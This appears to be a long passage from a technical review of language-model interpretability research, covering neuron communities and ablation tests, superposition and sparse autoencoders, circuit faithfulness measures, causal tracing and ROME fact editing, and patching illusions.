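Zero ablation makes the two necessity tests easier to pass and the sufficiency test harder, because any spoofing makes the prediction worse. A community that passes the sufficiency test has preserved the prediction even though the researchers set thousands of other neurons to an unusual value. The necessity results are less secure, as Yavuz's example shows, and resampling activations from other prompts would be a useful check.

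### Six neurons for "an"

One community raises the probability of words that begin with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", chosen regardless of whether the community passed the tests on them. They studied six of the community's neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14.

| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
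| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Remove everything except four always-on neurons | 3.15 |
| Keep only the six neurons and four always-on neurons | 0.053 |

The ten remaining neurons preserved most predictions, even though over 99.9% of the six layers' 86,016 MLP neurons had been removed. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential", but without the six neurons its top prediction is "crucial", which doesn't fit "an". Ablating six random neurons instead had almost no effect.

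Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons in their layers, including those six. Some of the other neurons must therefore make the prediction worse when the six are missing. Common expressions were an exception, as the model could still complete "to give you an" with "example" after the ablation.

Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the community had passed. For each subset, they kept its neurons and the always-on neurons, and removed all other MLP neurons in the six layers. The mean KL divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons and 4.56 with none. Removing any one of the six left it between 0.06 and 0.07, so testing them one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered.

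The neuron in layer 14 was the strongest by itself, with a KL divergence of 0.68. Adding the neuron from layer 5 lowered this to 0.07, almost as good as the full group. Yet the neurons from layers 5 and 12 together achieved about 0.2 without the one from layer 14. Shilov and colleagues call this pattern "redundant voting". The subset tests don't show whether the neurons contribute independently, as in the min(1, a + b) example, or whether the activations of later neurons change when earlier ones are missing. Recording those activations after each ablation would help to distinguish the two explanations.

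Other communities are much less redundant. One group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 helps the model repeat names from earlier in the text. In a passage about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", removing the group changed the next word from "Delta" to "location". Removing only one of its neurons, in layer 23, raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. If the model had been certain of a token, a divergence that large would mean the token's probability fell below 0.1%. Ablating neurons one at a time would have identified this neuron.

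A group of units can pass a necessity test even if smaller or different groups would have the same effect. Yavuz examined this with two-step questions, such as one where the model must identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* and then name a related character, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the activations they had when the model answered only the first step. In most cases this made the first-step answer, such as "Simba", more likely than the correct answer.

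Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In Qwen3-1.7B, four of the 12 neurons were enough to change the answer from Scar to Simba. Of the 28 cases in three models where the full group changed the answer, 17 had at least two non-overlapping subsets that could each change it. An explanation that names one set of neurons may therefore be one of several that would pass the same test.

### How many predictions the communities cover

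Shilov and colleagues counted a prompt as explained if at least one community passed all three tests on it. By this measure, communities explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of held-out prompts. Coverage fell to 8.7% when the same community had to explain at least four layers, and to 3.3% when it had to explain at least twelve. Very small communities, with at most 16 neurons, accounted for much of the one-layer coverage, explaining at least one layer on 6.7% of prompts.

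With thousands of communities, some will pass by luck. To estimate how many, Shilov and colleagues randomly exchanged neurons between communities within each layer and repeated the tests in a smaller experiment based on one million prompts. The shuffled communities explained at least one layer on about 3% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. The grouping therefore matters a good deal, but the 3% isn't entirely due to chance, because shuffling moves influential neurons into new groups without removing them, and a group may pass mainly because of one such neuron.

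The 10.3% also doesn't measure the share of predictions that the communities explain from start to finish, because the model has 32 layers, and explaining one layer's contribution leaves the other 31 and all the attention heads unexplained. Even a community that explains 12 layers depends on what the other 20 compute.

The covered prompts are also concentrated in a few kinds of prediction. A language model sorted the communities from one resolution into types. Common phrases made up 31.3% of the prompts these communities covered, and formatting, grammar and the suppression of particular words made up another 54.3%. Retrieval and computation, which includes recalling facts and doing arithmetic, made up only 2.9%. The labels may contain errors, but most of the coverage seems to come from fairly local choices of words and symbols.

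Part of the reason may be that the method covers only MLP neurons at the last token position. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 at their own positions before attention heads move the information to the end. The method would miss both those neurons and the heads. It also excludes the last two layers and, at any one resolution, assigns each neuron to a single community, although a neuron could take part in several behaviours.

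More than 10.3% of predictions may have a partial explanation in terms of a few neurons, because a behaviour may be too rare in the 10 million prompts, the attribution score may miss its neurons, or the clustering may split them up. Coverage depended heavily on the choice of clustering and attribution. The best single resolution covered only 5.7% of prompts, and scoring neurons by activation alone reduced coverage in the smaller experiment from 9.9% to 2.7%. Adding eight resolutions to the original six raised coverage only to 10.4%, so further gains would probably have to come from better data, attribution or grouping. A less disruptive ablation could also lower the figure, because some communities might fail the necessity test.

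## Neurons compared with learned features as units of explanation

Shilov and colleagues built their communities from single neurons. Many other researchers had given up on neurons as units of explanation, because a neuron often responds to things that seem unrelated. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. No short label fits such a neuron, and ablating it could affect all four kinds of text.

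The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. If it is right, the features a model uses are directions that span many neurons, and researchers should look for those directions instead of interpreting single neurons. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons, but the model needs to keep track of three features: Korean text, HTTP requests and citations. It can give each feature its own direction, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

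Korean text: (1, 0)

HTTP request: (−0.5, 0.87)

citation: (−0.5, −0.87)

The two numbers are the neurons' activations when only that feature is present. (Neurons in Llama and similar models can have negative activations.) To detect a feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the results and treats a negative total as zero. If the text is Korean, the activations are (1, 0) and the totals for the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The later layer gets 1, 0 and 0, which is correct because only the Korean feature is present.

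If Korean text and an HTTP request occur together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87). The totals are then 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features register at half strength. If all three features occur together, their directions cancel and nothing registers. The scheme therefore works only if the features rarely coincide. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them contain more than one. The model can then represent an extra feature while making few errors. An earlier paper on toy models by Bricken's group showed that small networks can learn such arrangements when features are rare.

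Both neurons in the example are polysemantic. The first responds to all three features, and the second is positive for HTTP requests and negative for citations. Choosing other directions wouldn't help, because two features could each have their own neuron but the third would have to share. Polysemanticity also makes ablation harder to interpret. Setting the second neuron to zero during an HTTP request leaves (−0.5, 0), which gives a total of 0.25 for both HTTP requests and citations. The later layer can no longer distinguish the two features, although neither is encoded in that neuron alone.

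### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. For example, two neurons could represent two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, yet both neurons respond to both features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points this out and adds that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained models comes from superposition and how much comes from feature directions that don't line up with individual neurons.

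A polysemantic neuron sometimes gives better predictions than one that responds to a single feature. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on/off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model can predict the next token with certainty when A is present, but must otherwise split its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training would therefore favour the polysemantic neuron.

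A neuron can also become polysemantic by accident. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights aligned several features with one neuron. Training then reinforced the overlap, even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Other neurons only look polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines neurons that are active on both meanings of words such as "bank" and finds that most of them respond to the form of the word. Standard measures count these neurons as evidence of superposition.

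Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* makes the broadest claim of this kind. In the extracts Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata argues that researchers, including himself, misread the evidence for superposition. He says poor tools, explanations or training can make a neuron look like an arbitrary mixture. He thinks most of the remaining cases are "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one thing gradually branches out to related things.

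His main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that is active on cat faces and the fronts of cars. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that made it a standard example of polysemanticity, but he now thinks it detects V shapes. According to Hindustan Times, the neuron is also active on pool tables but not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. This supports the V-shape description, because "cats and cars" wouldn't predict the response to pool tables. The unit that Mu and Andreas labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" is a similar case, because those objects share vertical rails.

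Cammarata also reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. IBTimes UK notes that he calls the essay a working hypothesis and that the technical paper is still to come.

Even if the audit is right, it doesn't rule out superposition. In the example with two neurons, three of the four poles have one meaning each (Korean text, HTTP requests and citations). Only the first neuron's negative pole is mixed, yet the layer still represents three features in two dimensions, and they interfere whenever they occur together. Hindustan Times reports a related worry from Neel Nanda, that one can know what a neuron responds to by itself without knowing what it does in combination with others.

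### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

An SAE takes a layer's activations x and tries to rebuild them from a small number of features. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, it computes

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here fᵢ is how active feature i is, dᵢ is its direction (a vector of length 1), and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights eᵢ, the constants cᵢ and b, and the directions dᵢ to minimise

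loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second, with strength λ, penalises feature activity, so the SAE learns to rebuild each x from only a few features. Without this penalty, the SAE could rebuild the same activations in many equally accurate ways, because it usually has more features than the layer has neurons.

Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of different sizes on 8 billion samples of activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, and concentrated on an SAE with 4,096 features. They argued that the typical feature was interpretable, and that several features had specific effects on the output and didn't correspond to any single neuron. Although the transformer was very small, the results made SAEs a leading tool in the field.

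Finding interpretable features doesn't prove that a model uses superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that methods for finding features can produce interpretable ones even where there is no superposition.

### Are learned features easier for people to recognise?

Until recently, there was little evidence on whether people find learned features easier to understand than neurons. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, note that Bricken and colleagues had compared 162 features and neurons, but that one author did all the ratings. The paper's March 2026 revision reports three experiments with 481 participants and two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16.

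They selected 80 neurons from each classifier and found a learned counterpart for each one. They took the 300 images that most activated the neuron, broke down the whole layer's activations on those images into ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which rebuilds activations as a sum of directions, as an SAE does, but requires all the numbers to be zero or positive.

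In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a learned direction and nine that did not. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group, so guessing would be right half the time.

If the first nine images all show monkeys and the others show none, people can find the answer without noticing which visual pattern matters. In the second and third experiments, the contrasting images therefore came from similar categories where possible.

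| Experiment | Correct with learned directions | Correct with neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary contrasts | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| ResNet50, similar categories | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| VGG16, similar categories | 81.5% | 77.1% |

All three differences were statistically significant. People also did better with learned directions from deeper layers, while their performance with neurons had no clear relationship with depth. Judging by gradients, the classifiers' decisions depended at least as much on the learned directions as on the neurons.

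This is good evidence that a learned direction is often easier to recognise than a neuron. But the advantage was only four to nine percentage points, and people did much better than chance with neurons too. The comparison also somewhat favoured the learned directions, because Colin and colleagues kept only the most prominent of ten for each neuron. An explanation of the whole layer would have to include the less prominent directions, which may be harder to recognise.

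### Errors, splitting and random networks

A neuron's activation is part of the model's own computation, but an SAE feature comes from an approximation to it. Arora and colleagues count this as a reason to prefer neurons. Nobody knows how to interpret the SAE's error, which is whatever it fails to reconstruct. If a circuit depends on this error, part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

The features also depend on how the SAE was trained. A larger SAE may split one feature into several narrower ones, for example replacing "city" with features for different countries' cities. In a related problem called absorption, a general feature is inactive in some cases it should cover because a narrower feature is active instead. For example, "Paris" might activate a "Paris" feature but not the "city" feature.

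The three-feature example shows how the penalty can encourage this. When Korean text and an HTTP request occur together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), which has length 1. Rebuilding them from the two original features requires both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single new feature pointing in this direction can rebuild them for a penalty of λ. If the combination is common enough and the SAE has spare features, training will favour a separate feature for "Korean text with an HTTP request", even if the model processes the two independently.

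SAEs can also produce convincing features from a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They had a language model describe a sample of the features, then tested whether it could use each description to tell which tokens activated the feature.

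In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that the same token never had a consistent representation, and the scores fell almost to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

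A random network can get high scores because text already has a simple structure. Each word is rare, and the network converts it into activations in a consistent way, so an SAE can find a feature that is active only on "Tuesday". Heap and colleagues found that the random networks' features tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represent more abstract concepts.

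The trained models' features differed from the random ones, but the usual scores didn't reflect the difference. A high score doesn't show that training produced the feature, let alone that the model uses it. Neuron labels also need to be compared with those from untrained models, since La Rosa and colleagues found high-scoring labels in untrained image classifiers too.

### Removing name features from GPT-2

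Removing a feature is the direct way to find out whether a model uses it. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, did this in GPT-2 small with prompts like Li and Janson's, in which the model has to continue a sentence about Mary and John with the right name.

Munigety, an independent researcher, trained an SAE with 1,024 features on activations from 2,000 such prompts, taken at the last token in layer 9. For each of the 16 names, at least one feature was strongly active when that name was the right answer and much less active when it was the wrong one.

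Ablating one of these features lowered the logit gap between the right and wrong names by 0.67 on average when the feature's own name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. The normal gap was about 3.7, so each feature's contribution was modest.

Munigety then removed several features at once. Removing one feature lowered accuracy from 100% to 98.4%, and removing 15 lowered it no further. He concluded that the features contribute to the answer but aren't necessary for it, because the model has redundant ways to find the name.

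Removing the ten most selective features together is a weaker test of redundancy than it appears, because they belonged to ten different names and a typical prompt lost at most one feature for its own answer. If each removal lowers the gap by 0.67 on one-sixteenth of the prompts, removing all ten should lower the average gap by 0.67 × 10/16 ≈ 0.42, close to the measured fall of 0.39. A better test would remove all the features related to one name, such as "Mary", from prompts where that name is the answer.

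Other results from the same study give better reasons for caution about selective features. The 15 features together explained only 31% of the variance in the activations, compared with 99.7% for the whole SAE, so the named features did not capture most of what the layer represented at that point.

More selective features tended to have smaller effects. The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the answer as when he wasn't, but removing it lowered the gap by only 0.34. The feature for "Jane" was 19 times as active when Jane was the answer, and removing it lowered the gap by 1.16. Across the ten features, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56, though this could be chance with so few. The ratio of activities is also unstable, because it becomes very large when a feature is almost inactive on the wrong name.

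Finally, Munigety changed the wording to sentences such as "it was Mary who handed a book to". The features still activated strongly on their own names, but the average effect of removing one was 0.42, compared with 0.89 in a separate test on the original wording. A feature can therefore still reliably indicate a name while its influence on the answer changes.

### Measuring whether a circuit is enough

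Instead of testing features one at a time, Arora and colleagues compared how many neurons and how many SAE features it takes to make a working circuit. They used two measures, faithfulness and completeness. Let m be how well the model performs a task, such as the logit difference between "are" and "is" after "The parents". Then

faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

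completeness = (m(circuit removed) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

"Circuit only" means setting every unit outside the circuit to its average activation, and "nothing" means doing this to all the units being compared. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full model and 0 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If removing the circuit leaves 0.4, its completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1.

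Completeness detects backup units that faithfulness misses. In the earlier example of redundant units, y = min(1, a + b), a and b are both normally 1, and ablation sets them to 0. A circuit containing only a has a faithfulness of 1, because a is enough to produce y. But its completeness is also 1, rather than the ideal 0, because b produces the same y when a is ablated. Only the circuit with both units has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

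### How few neurons a verb needs

Arora and colleagues applied these measures to Llama 3.1 8B as it chose verbs to agree with their subjects. They used four kinds of sentence, including harder ones where another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each kind, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the units by estimated effect and 40 other pairs to test the highest-ranked units.

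Earlier studies had concluded that circuits made of neurons were much larger than circuits made of SAE features. Arora and colleagues made two changes to the method.

Earlier comparisons of neurons with SAE features used the output of the MLP block, after the multiplication by the output weights. Each neuron adds a whole vector to this output, so its effect is spread across thousands of entries, and a circuit made of those entries has to be large. Measuring activations before this multiplication keeps the neurons separate. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than those made of SAE features.

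They also changed how they estimated a unit's effect. The standard method, integrated gradients, changes the unit's activation in small steps, as in the search for knowledge neurons, but starts from the unit's value on the alternative sentence instead of from zero. Arora and colleagues used ten steps, each requiring a separate pass through the model. The result is still an approximation.

The replacement, RelP, needs one pass. It treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear for the sentence in question. For example, Llama's MLP blocks use the function x·σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1. At x = −1.28, the function's value is −0.28 but its slope is zero, so an ordinary gradient attributes none of the output to the input. RelP holds σ(x) fixed at 0.22 and uses that as the slope, which accounts for the whole output (−1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28). It also holds attention weights and normalisation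 factors fixed, and halves the gradient where two signals multiply each other. These simplifications affect only the ranking, since the tests of the circuits use the original model.

With both changes, about 200 neurons (counting a neuron separately at each token position) gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. These circuits used a tiny fraction of the model's neurons and were about as small as those made of features from existing SAEs. Neurons also had an advantage when Arora and colleagues ranked units without the alternative sentences, which researchers often don't have for ordinary text.

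The result undermines a common argument for SAEs, that circuits made of neurons have to be large, but it doesn't show that the neurons are easy to understand. The task only requires choosing between two verb forms, and the attention heads are left intact, so 200 neurons are far from enough to write the sentence. Starting from 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues also needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%, far too many for a person to read.

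### From Dallas to Austin

To test something closer to reasoning, Arora and colleagues repeated an experiment that Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had done with learned features. Lindsey and colleagues studied how a model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They used transcoders, which are related to SAEs but learn to reproduce an MLP block's computation, not just its activations. They then used the transcoders to build attribution graphs, which show, for a given prompt, how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

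The graph for this question had features for Dallas, Texas and Austin, which suggests that the model identifies the state before naming its capital. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with large estimated effects. They picked 23 whose automated descriptions from Choi and colleagues were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched the categories that Lindsey and colleagues had found, although the model and the type of unit were different.

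The researchers tested each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4 and checking the model's new answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as one would expect if those neurons determined which state to use and other neurons made the model name a capital. Scaling the activations changed the top answer for five of the six groups, all except "state".

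They then tested the most important "say a capital" neuron on 50 similar questions, multiplying its activation by factors from 0 to 2. In most cases, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron therefore has a consistent role across many questions.

The experiment is good evidence that neurons can represent an intermediate step in the model's reasoning. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly for their clear descriptions, so the other 234 may be harder to explain. They also chose a factor for each group, and a negative factor can give a neuron an activation it would rarely have in normal use.

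The study doesn't establish that neurons are better than transcoder features for this purpose, because it didn't run both methods on the same model and questions. Arora and colleagues argue that new methods for learning features should be compared with neurons in this way. Recent work on circuits had often left out this comparison, so it's unclear how much the learned features add.

### Training models with fewer connections

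Another approach is to train a model whose neurons are easier to understand from the start. Bricken and colleagues first tried this by limiting how many neurons could be active at once, in some cases to one. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic, for the reason shown in their four-feature example.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead forced most of the model's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron was connected to only a few others. They then removed as much of the model as they could while preserving its performance on simple tasks, and found small circuits whose neurons often matched recognisable concepts.

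Sparse weights make it easier to follow a signal from one neuron to the next, the step at which circuits in Llama become unmanageable. But a model with sparser weights is less capable at a given size. Larger models reduced this loss, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Llama 3.1 8B, by comparison, has about 8 billion weights. A circuit in a specially trained model also needn't match the one an ordinary model uses for the same task.

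## Why a successful intervention can support a wrong explanation

When a researcher changes an activation X and the output Y changes, the experiment shows that X can affect Y. Researchers often draw the stronger conclusion that X is where the model represents or computes Y.

The stronger conclusion can be wrong even when the intervention works perfectly. The model may normally compute Y somewhere else, or the intervention may produce Y through a route the model doesn't otherwise use. Several incompatible explanations may pass the same test, and with a flexible enough method, a researcher can find almost any explanation they look for.

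### Tracing a fact through GPT-2

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues investigated where GPT-2 XL stores facts, such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown".

In the first run, they record all the activations. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "Space Needle", so the model will probably no longer answer "Seattle". In the third, they add the noise again but restore one activation to its value from the first run, then let the later layers recompute. The effect of that activation is

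indirect effect = P(Seattle | noise, activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Ablation tests whether the model still gives the same answer when a component is removed. Causal tracing damages the information about the subject, then tests whether restoring one activation to its correct value is enough to recover the answer.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

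Meng and colleagues also restored a state while holding the later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, so the effect of those layers depends on later MLP blocks. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers retrieve facts while the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention heads later copy this information to the end of the prompt.

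Other components can matter even when patching one produces a large recovery. When Munigety patched single attention heads in GPT-2 small, one head closed 102% of the gap between the corrupted and normal runs, yet other heads also closed part of it. Because the recoveries can add up to more than 100%, they don't measure each head's share of the explanation.

### Changing the fact in the weights

To test their proposal, Meng and colleagues used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to edit the weights of one MLP layer. ROME applies the rank-one formula from GAN rewriting to the layer's output matrix, so that the layer returns a new value v\* for a chosen key k\*.

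The key k\* is the list of neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over short texts that end with that name. The value v\* is an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris". Gradient descent finds v\*, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". Because the output step is linear, the formula gives the edit exactly, without the further search that GAN layers needed.

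Meng and colleagues tested the edits on CounterFact, a new set of false facts. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the original one, first on the edited prompt and then on paraphrases. The last column shows how often it still assigned the higher probability to the correct answer for similar subjects, which the edit should not affect.

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
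|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |

After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer. Edits work in only one direction, so changing what the model writes after "The Space Needle is" doesn't change what it writes after "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

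Meng and colleagues found that their edits generalised best when applied at the subject's last token in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. Causal tracing had identified the same region, so they took this result as evidence of both where and how the model stores facts.

### Editing a fact where tracing does not find it

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared results fact by fact, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, already got right. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, editing a layer should work best for the facts that tracing locates in that layer.

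An edit's success score is the increase in the new answer's probability divided by the largest increase possible. If the probability of "Paris" rises from 0.02 to 0.99, the score is 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero.

They then predicted the score from the choice of layer, the tracing effect, or both. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

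These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation between facts for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with paraphrases, similar subjects, a second dataset and GPT-2 XL. The high scores also weaken the original inference, because an edit that works at nearly every layer can't show which layer held the fact.

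A possible reason is that layers add their outputs to a shared residual stream. If layer 17 normally adds 3 to the logit for "Seattle", an edit to layer 6 that ends up adding 10 to the logit for "Paris" will change the answer, although the original fact is still in layer 17. Hase and colleagues suggest something similar: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

They also tried to make editing more like tracing. One variant trained the model to give the correct answer even with noise added to the subject, as in the tracing runs. Tracing then explained about 3% more of the variance than the choice of layer alone. This was one of the strongest relationships they found, but it was too weak to help choose a layer.

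Hase and colleagues think causal tracing is still useful for a different question, namely where the model carries information about a fact while processing a prompt. ROME does work better at the last token of the subject than at other tokens, as tracing suggested. But a successful edit at a location may add no evidence that the fact is stored there.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, took methods for training a model's overall behaviour and adapted them to find the best possible edit at a single location. They compared the best edit at a proposed location with the best edits at random ones. In their example, edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the full model. A researcher who had tested only the proposed location would have seen a targeted change and might have taken it as confirmation that the location was correct.

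People can use ROME without claiming to know where a model stores information. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements in language models, applies it at a software library's default layer, without causal tracing.

### A patch that opens an unused route

An intervention can also produce the expected output through a part of the model that normally does nothing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this for subspace patching, which replaces an activation vector's value along one direction and leaves the rest alone. If h holds the original activations, h′ those from another input, and v is a direction of length 1, the patched activations are

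h + ((h′ − h)·v)v

Their example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values and returns x again:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only h₃ carries the signal. The output ignores h₁, and although h₂ could affect the output, it is always zero.

We now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), a mixture of h₁ and h₂. The difference between the activations is (4, 0, 4), and its component along v is (2, 2, 0). The patched activations are (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

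The network behaves as if its input were 5, but h₃ is still 1. The patch used the difference in h₁, which normally has no effect, to switch on h₂, which is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ disconnected and h₂ dormant. Someone who saw only the output might conclude that v is where the network represents x.

They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John, where the model must supply the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 carry information about which of the two positions holds the repeated name, and that the MLP block in layer 8 contributes almost nothing.

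Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by gradient descent, to look for one that would make the model behave as if the names were in the opposite order. They searched first in the activations of layer 8's MLP neurons and then in the residual stream after that layer. They tested the directions on sentences with different names, places and wording.

| What they patched | Reduction in logit gap | Predictions flipped |
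|---|---|---|
| MLP: direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: all neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A reduction of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. In the MLP block, one direction seemed to control much of the gap, while patching every neuron slightly increased it. The effect also mostly disappeared without the disconnected part, which can't influence the output by itself. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, as one would expect if the model really uses that direction. (The definition of "disconnected" is less exact there, because it considers only the three attention heads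 thought to read the signal.)

MLP blocks are prone to this effect. Each block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect the residual stream. A search can therefore combine many disconnected directions with dormant ones. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

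The same mechanism may explain why ROME works in so many layers. Makelov and colleagues showed that a rank-one edit is often close to an intervention along one direction of the MLP neurons. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the edit's success score fell below 0.001. A ROME edit could therefore work by switching on a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

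In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group developed DAS, object to both the test and the word "illusion". They first applied the test to h₃, the obviously correct direction in the small network. Its vector (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the second part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction looks like an illusion too.

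The misleading direction does slightly better in the same calculation, with an output of 2.6. Makelov and colleagues' code first rescales the remaining part to length 1, which gives an output of 5 for both directions. Neither version distinguishes the correct direction from the misleading one, because the network has only one output, so removing the disconnected part of any direction leaves the same line. This supports the objection for the small network, but the test can be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP block has 768 outputs.

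Wu and colleagues also argue that the GPT-2 result was too weak to need explaining. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. They point out that a change in the logit gap can look large without mattering. For example, lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the gap.

But the gap in this experiment was usually about 3.5, which makes the right name 33 times as likely as the wrong one. Reducing the gap by 46.7% lowers that ratio to about 6.5. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, and that three such components together would change the answer.

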